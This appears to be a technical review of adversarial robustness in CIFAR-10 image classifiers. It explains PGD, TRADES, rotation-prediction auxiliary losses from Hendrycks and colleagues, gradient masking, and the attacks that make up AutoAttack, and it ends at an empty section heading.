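# Self-supervised auxiliary tasks for adversarial robustness in image classifiers: methods and evidence

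## Background: adversarial attacks, adversarial training and pretext tasks

An image classifier is a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Classifiers that do very well on ordinary images fail on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to make the network misclassify them. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated afresh at every step. This prevents only some of these errors, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

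One way to improve adversarial training is to train the network on a second task whose correct answers can be generated automatically, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. Researchers call such a task self-supervised because it needs no human labelling. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) reported in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that adding a self-supervised task to adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by 5.6 percentage points. Most experiments on this method use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, in ten classes.

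### The attacker and the budget

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and is allowed to do. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute how a change to any pixel would affect the output. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and often builds attacks against a substitute network in the hope that they will also work on the target. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using its own weights, and its accuracy fell to 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the same attack was computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when it was computed on a copy without adversarial training. Attacks built on a substitute network are therefore an easier test, and white-box accuracy is the better measure of a defence.

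The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. This is an ℓ∞ limit, named after the norm that measures a set of changes by its largest member. Each CIFAR-10 pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, all whole numbers from 0 to 255. The usual budget of 8/255 allows each value to move up or down by eight levels, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Papers write this limit as 8, 8/255 or 0.031, depending on how they scale the pixels. Changing one value by eight levels has little effect, but the attacker may change all 3,072 values in the image at once, each in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error.

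*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that a budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong for such small images, so strong that simple detectors catch nearly all the attacked ones. This objection matters more for deploying a classifier than for comparing two training methods under the same budget.

### Projected gradient descent

Gradient-based attacks use the classifier's loss, which is high when the network gives the true label a low probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, whether increasing it would increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes this gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε, the maximum allowed change, in the direction that increases the loss.

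Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y its true label, θ the network's weights, L the loss and α the step size. Π is projection, which moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one.

Suppose a red value was 120 in the original photograph and the budget allows it to range from 112 to 128. The attack starts at a random point within the budget, and after some steps the value is 127. If the gradient there is +0.003, the attack uses only its sign and adds the step size of 2, giving 129. The projection then reduces the value to 128. If the gradient were negative, the value would fall to 125 and the projection would not change it. Implementations also keep values between 0 and 255, so a value that began at 250 cannot exceed 255. PGD-20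 applies this update to the whole image twenty times.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at different places with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This is decent evidence, but a failed attack does not prove that no successful one exists, so accuracy measured under attack may exceed the true worst-case accuracy but cannot fall below it. The measured accuracy also depends heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 56.1% under the one-step method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

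### Adversarial training and TRADES

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal of adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

E denotes the average over images and labels. The inner part is the attack, a search for the change δ that most increases the loss at the current weights. The outer part is training, a search for weights that keep this worst-case loss small. In practice, the program runs PGD on each image in a batch, then makes an ordinary training step on the attacked images with their true labels. The attacks must be recomputed for every batch because the weights have changed.

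Mądry and colleagues trained a network with seven attack steps of size 2 at ε = 8. It reached 87.3% accuracy on unmodified test images and 45.8% under PGD-20. After normal training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on unmodified images, but Hendrycks and colleagues measured 0.0% under PGD-20 for a normally trained network. Adversarial training therefore gained robustness but lost about eight points on unmodified images. Its objective has no term for unmodified images, and only the size of the training budget controls how much accuracy on them is lost.

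TRADES supplies the dial. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity. An image counts as an error under attack either because the network already gets it wrong, or because the network gets it right but some allowed change flips the answer. They call the share of the first kind natural error and the share of the second kind boundary error, and the two add up to the robust error. Their training objective has a term for each:

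min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output on the clean image and x′ ranges over the images within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second term doesn't use the label; it penalises the network when its output on an attacked image differs from its output on the clean one, whether or not the clean output is correct. Zhang and colleagues write β as 1/λ, but work on auxiliary tasks usually uses λ for the weight on the second task.

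Raising β increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy, and each further gain in robustness comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks, a common mid-sized design, on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked them with PGD-20. The last column shows the difference between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Difference (points) |
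|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 32.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

In TRADES, raising β from 1 to 2 adds 3.5 points of accuracy under attack and loses 1.8 points on clean images. Raising it from 4 to 5 adds 0.4 points and loses 1.2. On a larger network, however, TRADES with β = 1 beat the method of Mądry and colleagues on both measures, with 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy, compared with the 87.30% and 47.04% that Zhang and colleagues list for that method.

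### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the gap

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a named attack. The clean-robust gap is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, in percentage points, and it estimates the boundary error by the identity behind TRADES. The gap is a misleading measure of progress because it also shrinks when clean accuracy falls.

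This happens in the last two rows of the table, where the gap narrows by 1.57 points between β = 4 and β = 5, and three quarters of that is lost clean accuracy. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a clearer example. They deliberately undertrained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, so that its clean accuracy was 86.79% instead of the 94.52% of a fully trained one. Both scored 0% under PGD, so the undertrained network had a gap almost eight points smaller but was no more robust. An adversarially trained network with nearly the same clean accuracy, 86.27%, kept 44.81% accuracy under attack.

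Even a useless classifier can have no gap between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues describe a toy problem that divides a line into segments of width ε with alternating labels. A perfect classifier scores 100% on clean points but 0% under attack, because an attack can move any point into a neighbouring segment. A classifier that labels every point "positive" scores 50% on both.

A weak attack also narrows the gap between clean and robust accuracy, because it misses images that a stronger attack would flip. A result should therefore include both accuracies and name the attack. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, lists both figures and measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The TRADES network trained with β = 6 appears there with 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy; Zhang and colleagues had measured 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20.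 An entry with 83.48% clean and 53.34% robust accuracy ranks above it, although its robust accuracy is just 0.26 points higher and its clean accuracy is 1.44 points lower. The ranking alone would hide this trade-off, and whether it is worthwhile is for the user to decide.

### Pretext tasks and the auxiliary head

A pretext task is a self-supervised task whose labels the computer makes from the image itself. Researchers don't need the answers; they use the task to make a network develop features, which are the internal measurements of an image that it needs to answer correctly.

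Rotation prediction is the simplest example. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018) rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and train a network to predict the rotation of each copy. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct rotation, averaged over the four copies. They use right angles because flipping and transposing the pixel grid produces these rotations exactly, without resampling blur that the network could use to identify them. The task makes sense because people usually photograph things upright, though the rotation cannot be determined from a picture of only a ball.

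The resulting features are surprisingly good for classification. Gidaris and colleagues trained the first two blocks of a CIFAR-10 network on rotation alone, then trained only the last block with class labels. This network reached 91.16% accuracy, against 92.80% for the same network trained with labels throughout. However, the quality of the features depends heavily on which layer they come from. In a five-block rotation network, a classifier built on the second block's output scored 89.76%, while one built on the fifth scored only 50.37% because the last layers had specialised in rotation.

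Jigsaw puzzles are harder to set up. Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, cut an image into a 3×3 grid and shuffle the tiles. Nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders, so they fix a much smaller list in advance and train the network to predict which order on the list was used. The network could solve the puzzle just by matching edges or brightness across neighbouring tiles, so they leave random gaps between tiles, averaging 11 pixels. They also jitter the colours and use grey images so that the network cannot rely on colour fringes from the lens.

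*Selfie* (Trinh, Luong and Le, 2019) trains a network to identify missing patches of an image. It divides a 32×32 image into sixteen 8×8 patches and hides some of them. The network condenses the visible patches into one vector, adds an embedding for one hidden position, and compares the result with each hidden patch to choose the one that belongs there. The wrong options are hard to rule out because they come from the same image. Late in training, when the network still makes mistakes, it mostly confuses patches with similar content, such as two pieces of sky.

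All three papers train on the pretext task first and on the real task afterwards. The alternative is to train on both together with an auxiliary head. The shared layers, which are all the layers before the class scores, turn an image into a vector of features. One output layer predicts the class from that vector, and the auxiliary head, a second output layer, predicts the rotation from it. The training loss is the classification loss plus λ times the pretext loss, where λ is the auxiliary weight, and both losses adjust the shared layers. The head can be removed after training, leaving a classifier of the original size and speed. The head's position may cause difficulty because it needs rotation features in the last shared layer, where the block-by-block figures of Gidaris and colleagues suggest that rotation features and class features have least in common.

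### Shape, texture and the case for orientation

Training a classifier to predict an image's rotation may help it resist attacks if the task pushes the shared features towards shape. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the idea with a zebra. Stripes may be enough to identify the animal, but an upside-down zebra also has stripes, so predicting its orientation requires some information about its shape. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most eight levels can disturb fine patterns but can hardly alter an outline, so features based on shape should be more reliable under attack.

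The premise that image classifiers rely on texture comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, who made images with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the large ImageNet collection, chose it 22.1% of the time. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that these images also spread the texture over the background, which biases the test towards texture. When they instead removed one cue at a time, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with the texture smoothed away, but only 28% with the image shuffled in a 6×6 grid of patches, which destroys local shape. On this evidence, the simple view that texture drives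 these classifiers is wrong, or at least badly overstated.

The link between texture and adversarial attacks is also weak. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label but are brittle and make no sense to people. People do understand textures such as elephant skin, so textures and these patterns overlap at most partly. Some adversarial examples may not use such patterns either. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of "adversarial bugs", which come from weaknesses specific to one set of weights.

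Training a network to predict rotation makes it favour shape somewhat more. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained networks on rotation, froze their convolutional layers and fitted a classifier on top. On images with conflicting shape and texture, the share of shape choices rose from 21.9% to 32.3% for ResNet-50 and from 29.8% to 47.0% for the older AlexNet. Adding rotated images to ordinary training barely changed that share (19.4% against 19.5%), so the effect seems to come from having to predict the angle. But for ResNet-50 the share rose mostly because the network became worse at texture: correct texture answers fell from 48.2% to 29.8%, while correct shape answers only went from 13.5% to 14.2%. Ordinary training with stronger colour changes, blur and cropping produced a higher shape share than rotation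 did, 40.4%.

Adversarial training already makes networks rely more on shape and less on texture, so the rotation task may have less to add. Zhang and Zhu repainted test images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, in other styles to destroy their texture. A normal network still got 7.25% right of the images it had classified correctly before repainting, compared with 18.81% for a network adversarially trained at ε = 8. However, relying more on shape is not always better. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their training, and found that shape preference alone could not explain how well they handled attacks, corrupted images and sketches.

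## Adding rotation prediction to adversarial training

Hendrycks and colleagues modify the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues by adding a rotation loss both to the objective that the network minimises and to the objective that PGD maximises when it perturbs the training images. They use standard values for the learning rate and the other settings.

### The network and one training step

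The network is WRN-40-2, a Wide Residual Network with 40 layers and twice the basic number of channels in its convolutional blocks. The auxiliary head takes the same feature vector as the classification head and returns four probabilities, one each for rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

Training goes through the photographs in batches of 128, after random cropping and mirroring. For each image in the batch, the program does four things:

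1. It runs ten PGD steps of about two levels each within the budget of 8/255, following the gradient of the classification loss plus the rotation loss.
2. It makes four copies of the attacked image, one at each rotation.
3. It computes class probabilities for the upright copy and rotation probabilities for all four copies.
4. It adds the two losses, with a weight on the second, and adjusts the network to reduce the total.

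With x′ for the attacked image and y for its true class, the training loss is

L_total = L_class(x′, y) + λ · L_rot(x′)

L_rot(x′) = ¼ · [ L(x′ at 0°, "0°") + L(x′ at 90°, "90°") + L(x′ at 180°, "180°") + L(x′ at 270°, "270°") ]

Each L is a cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. Hendrycks and colleagues set the auxiliary weight λ to 0.5. At λ = 0, the formula reduces to the training loss of Mądry and colleagues.

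The attack comes before the rotation, so each photograph yields one attacked image, which is then rotated to four orientations. The pixel changes rotate with the image, so a single set of changes has to raise the classification loss and all four rotation losses at once. Only the upright copy contributes to the classification loss, so the classifier never has to recognise rotated objects.

Training on all four rotated copies of an image together follows Gidaris and colleagues, who found in early experiments that this worked much better than picking one rotation at random for each image. They also compared different sets of angles by the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier that used the learned features. Four rotations gave 89.06%, eight rotations at 45-degree intervals gave 88.51%, and the pair 0 and 180 degrees gave 87.46%. Those networks had no adversarial training, so the results support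 using four rotations to learn features but don't show whether four is best for robustness.

The rotation head is not used at test time, so PGD maximises only the classification loss. This does not weaken the attack, because the head does not affect the predicted class.

### The loss for one image

Suppose the photograph shows a horse, and PGD has already altered it. On the upright copy, the class output gives "horse" a probability of 0.40. The classification loss is −ln 0.40 = 0.916. The rotation head then gives these probabilities to the correct rotation of each copy (all the numbers in this example are invented):

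| Copy | Probability of the correct rotation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 180° | 0.60 | 0.511 |
| 270° | 0.40 | 0.916 |

The four losses average 0.586. Half of that is 0.293, so the total training loss for the image is 0.916 + 0.293 = 1.209.

With λ = 0.5 and an average over four copies, each copy's rotation loss counts for one eighth as much as the classification loss. If training raised the probability of "horse" from 0.40 to 0.50, the total loss would fall by 0.223. The same increase in the probability of the correct rotation for the 270° copy would lower it by only 0.028. Classification therefore dominates, though less than this comparison suggests, since the losses from all four copies affect the shared layers. An untrained network that spreads its probabilities evenly has a classification loss of ln 10 = 2.303 and a rotation loss of ln 4 = 1.386,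 so rotation makes up 23% of the total after weighting.

In the PGD steps, Hendrycks and colleagues add the rotation loss at full strength, which gives it twice the weight, relative to classification, that it has in the network's training loss. For the horse, the attack tries to increase 0.916 + 0.586 = 1.502. They give no reason for the difference, but it matters little, because leaving rotation out of the attack altogether gave similar results.

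### Accuracy under PGD

Hendrycks and colleagues compared three versions of WRN-40-2 on CIFAR-10, attacking each at ε = 8/255. The last column is clean accuracy minus accuracy under PGD-20.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | PGD-100 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 |
| Adversarial | 84.2 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 39.4 |
| Adversarial + rotation | 83.5 | 50.4 | 50.4 | 33.1 |

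On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, adding rotation prediction to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points. This narrowed the gap between them by 6.3 points, and nearly nine tenths of the narrowing came from higher robust accuracy.

Rotation prediction gained eight points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, which is a good ratio by the standards of this field. In the TRADES figures given earlier, raising β from 1 to 2 gained about two points for each point lost. The comparison is rough, since the networks differ and ordinary adversarial training may be a weak baseline that is easy to improve. Even so, the rotation task did more than trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy at the usual rate.

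Hendrycks and colleagues describe clean accuracy as unchanged despite the 0.7-point drop. The drop may well be noise, since their table reports no spread across training runs. The gain of 5.6 points is much harder to attribute to chance. If the two accuracies came from separate samples of 10,000 images, the standard error of their difference would be about 0.7 points, one eighth of the gain. This calculation covers only variation from the sampling of test images, not variation between training runs, which only repeated training could measure.

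Hendrycks and colleagues also attacked the networks trained at 8/255 with seven budgets from 4/255 to 10/255. The rotation network's advantage grew with the budget. Some growth is inevitable, because the rotation network is slightly behind at a budget of zero, where robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. The results at 9/255 and 10/255 are more informative, because the advantage held even though neither network had been trained on changes that large.

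From the same sweep, Hendrycks and colleagues report that the rotation network can withstand changes up to 11% larger than the ordinary adversarially trained network can, with no loss of accuracy. At a budget of eight levels, 11% is 0.9 of a level, so the 5.6-point gain offsets slightly less than one extra brightness level per pixel value for the attacker. Robust accuracy falls steeply as the budget grows in this range, so a modest increase in the size of change a network tolerates produces a large difference in percentage points.

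### Checks on the attack

PGD-100 tests whether PGD-20 stopped too early. PGD-20 takes steps of two levels, while PGD-100 takes steps of 0.3 levels. Both can cross the whole allowed range of 16 levels, but PGD-100 can settle much more precisely on a perturbation that fools the network. Each adversarially trained network had the same accuracy under both attacks, to one decimal place, and Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the attacks have converged.

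Both attacks have converged, at least in the sense that more steps of this kind would not help, but they follow the gradient of the same loss and would share any weakness in it. A defence can do well under PGD because its gradients point in unhelpful directions, even though harmful changes exist within the perturbation budget. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation, and several published defences had already failed because of it by 2019.

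To rule out misleading gradients, Hendrycks and colleagues tried SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an attack that never computes the network's gradient. It changes the image slightly at random, records how the output changes, and estimates from many trials which changes push the network toward an error. If a network's gradients are misleading, SPSA should find adversarial examples that PGD misses.

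They write that they "failed to notice any performance degradation compared to standard PGD training", but they give no accuracy figure, number of random trials or number of test images, so a reader cannot check the result. The sentence is also ambiguous. It may mean that the rotation network did no worse under SPSA than an ordinary adversarially trained network did, or that SPSA did no more damage than PGD. Only the second would be direct evidence against obfuscation. The result is somewhat reassuring, but SPSA with few trials is a weak attack, and stronger tests came later.

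Gradient obfuscation usually comes from a component that breaks or randomises the gradient, such as a rounding step or random noise at the input. The finished classifier here is an ordinary network with no such component, and only its training was unusual. This makes obfuscation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since training alone can produce a loss surface on which PGD gets stuck.

### A smaller gain on top of TRADES

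The rotation loss is an extra term, so it can be added to other training objectives too. Hendrycks and colleagues added it to TRADES, and their best combined model had robust accuracy 1.22 percentage points higher than TRADES alone and 7.79 points higher than ordinary adversarial training.

Subtracting one from the other shows that TRADES alone gained 6.57 points over ordinary adversarial training. If the baseline in this comparison is the 44.8% network from the main experiment, the four robust accuracies are approximately these:

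| Base method | Without rotation (%) | With rotation (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8 | 50.4 | 5.6 |
| TRADES | 51.4 | 52.6 | 1.2 |

Rotation prediction improves robust accuracy less than a quarter as much when added to TRADES as when added to ordinary adversarial training. If the gains from rotation and TRADES were independent, the two together would have added 12.2 points, but they added 7.8. TRADES therefore already provides much of the benefit that the rotation loss gives an ordinary adversarially trained network. On robust accuracy alone, TRADES is the better choice of the two, by an estimated one point, and it needs no auxiliary head.

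It is also unclear how much of the remaining 1.22 points is due to rotation. Hendrycks and colleagues leave the implementation details to their code and don't give the clean accuracy of either TRADES model. Without the clean accuracies, readers can't tell whether the combined model is better overall or only trades clean accuracy for robustness. TRADES can easily make that trade without rotation. In the earlier table, raising β from 2 to 4 increased robust accuracy by 2.0 points, more than the 1.22 points here, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. The 1.22-point gain also comes from their "best-performing" combination, and picking the best of several models tends to overstate the gain. By the rough estimate used above, 1.22 points is less than two standard errors.

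The rotation gain on TRADES is still real, but the 5.6 points measure what rotation prediction adds to a fairly weak baseline. For a good modern defence, a better starting estimate is closer to one point.

### Which part of the method does the work

The method changes both the training loss and the attack, so either could be responsible for the gain. PGD also attacks the rotation head, which might produce better training images for the classifier. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues retrained the network with the rotation loss still in the training objective, but with an attack that targeted only the classification loss. This version performed about as well as the original, so they conclude that the rotation loss in training is the crucial component.

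The conclusion is reasonable, although the paper again gives no figures, and "similar" could mean a difference of a point or so. In this version the rotation head still trains on attacked images, but the attack that made them has a different goal. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether training the head on clean images would work equally well. Later work examined that separately.

The finding is useful in practice because attacking the rotation head takes a lot of computation. Ordinary adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs eleven forward and backward passes per image, ten for the attack and one for the weight update. If both the attack and the update use the rotation loss, each pass must handle four rotated copies, which makes the total 44. If the attack targets only the class, only the update needs four copies, and the total is 14. These counts come from the formulas, not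 from measured running times, but most of the extra computation appears to bring very little benefit.

The benefit of the rotation task might come simply from training on rotated images. Rotation augmentation can test this by adding the rotated copies to the training set under their ordinary class labels, without asking the network to predict rotation. Hendrycks and colleagues ran this control, but in a different experiment, on networks without adversarial training. They tested these networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of ordinary damage, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five strengths each.

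| Training (no attacks) | Average accuracy on damaged images (%) |
|---|---|
| Normal | 72.3 |
| Normal + rotation augmentation | 63.7 |
| Normal + rotation prediction | 76.9 |

On damaged images, augmentation lowered accuracy by 8.6 points and rotation prediction raised it by 4.6, so the benefit comes from the prediction task. Augmentation gives all four rotated copies of an image the same label, which trains the network to ignore orientation, whereas rotation prediction requires it to track orientation. Augmentation also makes the network use some of its capacity on sideways and upside-down objects that never appear in the test.

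This experiment doesn't establish that the same pattern holds under attack. The normally trained network averages 72.3% on randomly damaged images, but it would classify almost no images correctly under PGD. A direct test would train a network on rotated attacked images with class labels alone, then measure its accuracy under PGD. Without that test, some part of the 5.6 points could still come from exposure to four times as many attacked images per batch.

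The results for individual kinds of damage only loosely fit the idea that rotation prediction makes a network depend less on fine detail. Accuracy rose by 11.6 points under Gaussian noise and 11.4 under glass blur, both of which spoil fine patterns but leave outlines mostly visible. But it also rose by 8.9 points on images with altered contrast, which weakens fine patterns without removing them, and fell slightly under JPEG compression, which does discard fine detail.

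### The reviewers' objections

The three reviewers who assessed the work of Hendrycks and colleagues for NeurIPS 2019 liked the experiments but were less happy with the explanation. One asked what is special about rotations and whether any self-supervised task would do. Another asked whether the gain came from the change to the training loss or the change to the attack, and wanted to see other pretext tasks. The third considered the novelty limited and the improvement unsurprising, arguing that self-supervision works as a kind of data augmentation and that extra data generally helps.

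The most direct answer to the question about the two changes came from the experiment that left the rotation head out of the attack. The augmentation control resolves the third reviewer's objection for corrupted images, where extra rotated data hurt performance, but the objection still stands for adversarial attacks.

The first reviewer also worried about the fall in clean accuracy from 94.8% to 83.5%, but misread the table. Adversarial training accounts for 10.6 of those 11.3 points, and rotation prediction for only 0.7.

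It remained unclear why rotation prediction helps against attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues describe self-supervision as a strong regulariser, an extra constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data in fragile ways. This is plausible but doesn't explain why rotation in particular would help. Gidaris and colleagues argue that to tell how far a picture has been turned, a network has to find the main object, recognise what it is and know which way up such things normally appear. Their maps of network activity showed that the rotation network was most active around eyes, noses, tails and heads. But a normally trained classifier was most active in roughly the same regions, so the maps give no clear reason why adding rotation prediction to classification should change much.

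In another experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues corrupted some of the class labels in the CIFAR-10 training set. A network trained with rotation prediction had an average error of 21.8%, against 27.4% without it. This improvement is easier to explain, because the rotation labels remain correct when class labels are corrupted and still give the network a reliable training signal. That explanation doesn't apply to adversarial training, where the class labels are already correct.

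The final version also didn't test other pretext tasks against attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues did add a second task, predicting how an image had been shifted, when they trained networks to detect images of unfamiliar classes. On a selection of 30 ImageNet classes, this raised the detection score from 65.3% with rotation prediction alone to 77.9%, where 50% is chance. So rotation isn't uniquely useful for detecting unfamiliar images, but this result doesn't show whether predicting shifts would also help a network resist attacks.

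The reviewer who had asked for other tasks raised the score slightly after the authors' reply but still leaned toward rejection and remained unclear about why predicting rotations should help. The area chair nevertheless recommended accepting the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, noting that empirical results often come before the theory that explains them.

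## Testing a gain with attacks stronger than PGD

Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 did not lower the accuracy of Hendrycks and colleagues' rotation network, but other kinds of attack might have. PGD can stop improving long before it finds the most damaging image within the budget.

### Why more PGD steps may not help

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD for 1,000 steps with each of seven step sizes against TRADES networks and the networks of Mądry and colleagues. With every step size, the loss tended to level off early and at a lower value than it reached under an attack with an adjustable step size. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

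PGD's weakness comes partly from its fixed step size. Large steps cover the allowed range quickly but overshoot near a peak of the loss, while small steps settle precisely on a nearby peak that may be low. PGD-100 takes smaller steps than PGD-20, so it corrects the overshooting but can still end on a low peak.

The loss function can fail too. PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is

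∇ₓ CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

Here z stands for the logits, the raw class scores that the network converts to probabilities p, and y is the true class. If the network gives nearly all the probability to the true class, then 1 − p_y and the pᵢ of every other class are close to zero, so the gradient is too. PGD still works with a small gradient because it uses only the sign. But if the numbers become too small for the computer to store, they are rounded to zero and have no sign. PGD then stops changing the image, and the evaluation counts it as correctly classified under attack.

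Overconfident outputs can thus cause gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation, which Hendrycks and colleagues tried to rule out. With masking, adversarial examples exist within the budget, but the gradient does not lead to them. Taking more steps along that gradient won't help, nor will a second attack that relies on it. Most papers that Croce and Hein examined still relied on PGD or weaker versions of it.

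### APGD and its step-halving rule

Croce and Hein address the step-size problem with Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. The first step size is 2ε, or 16 levels at the usual budget, enough to cross the whole allowed range. APGD checks progress at fixed points that get closer together as the search narrows. In a 100-step run, these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

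At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size did not change at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

For example, there are 19 steps between steps 22 and 41. If 14 of them (74%) increased the loss, APGD halves the step size, but if 15 did, the first condition doesn't apply. After halving, the attack continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

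Each update also uses momentum, combining three quarters of the newly computed move with a quarter of the previous one. The user sets only the total number of steps. This makes the test fairer, because a researcher who has to choose a step size can unintentionally choose one that makes the defence look stronger than it is.

### The DLR loss

Attacking the logits directly is one way to avoid vanishing cross-entropy gradients. The Carlini–Wagner loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the true class, so it is positive when the image is misclassified. It does not flatten out as the probabilities approach 0 and 1, but it still depends on the scale of the logits, and an extreme scale could in principle mask its gradient too.

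Croce and Hein remove this dependence by dividing by another difference between logits. They call the result the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3), where the maximum is over the wrong classes

The denominator is the largest logit minus the third largest. DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image and is positive only for a misclassified one.

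Suppose a network with three classes looks at a photograph of a horse and gives logits of 3 for horse, 2 for deer and 0 for dog. Someone then multiplies all its logits by ten. The predicted class stays the same for every possible image, so the network is exactly as robust as before. These are the effects on the two losses:

| | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Horse, deer, dog | 3, 2, 0 | 30, 20, 0 |
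| Probability of "horse" | 0.705 | 0.99995 |
| Weight of the horse term in the cross-entropy gradient | 0.295 | 0.00045 |
| DLR | −0.333 | −0.333 |

The weight in the third row, measured relative to the gradient of the original horse logit, falls by a factor of about 650, even though the logits now change ten times as fast. If the multiplier were 200, the wrong classes would have a combined probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, which standard single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. DLR and its gradient with respect to the image do not change, because DLR's numerator and denominator grow by the same factor.

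Croce and Hein found that PGD was nearly useless against a published defence that controls the shape of a network's decision boundaries through its level sets, because the cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more effective.

Changing the loss also mattered more than changing the step rule. On 43 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the fixed-step version of PGD that was most often the strongest, using cross-entropy. It was 54.00% under APGD with cross-entropy and 48.53% under APGD with DLR. Much of the drop from switching to DLR comes from a few defences on which cross-entropy fails badly. But a researcher can't know in advance whether a new defence is one of them, so trying an attack with a different loss is a better use of time than running another thousand PGD steps.

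### FAB, Square Attack and the full AutoAttack test

AutoAttack combines both versions of APGD with two other kinds of attack. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. It treats the boundary between the true class and a chosen wrong class as flat and moves the image towards it. FAB needs gradients, but it takes them from the logits, so saturated probabilities are less of a problem.

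Square Attack uses no gradients, not even estimated ones like SPSA's. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network's scores closer to an error. It can therefore succeed where the loss surface is too irregular for any gradient to be useful.

The standard configuration runs APGD once with cross-entropy and nine times with targeted DLR, using a different wrong class as the target each time. On CIFAR-10, this covers every wrong class. The targeted version of DLR has a slightly different denominator but is still independent of scale. FAB also runs against nine targets, and each APGD and FAB run takes 100 steps. Square Attack gets 5,000 queries, each of which returns the network's scores for an altered image. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network still classifies it correctly under every attack.

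### Results on published defences

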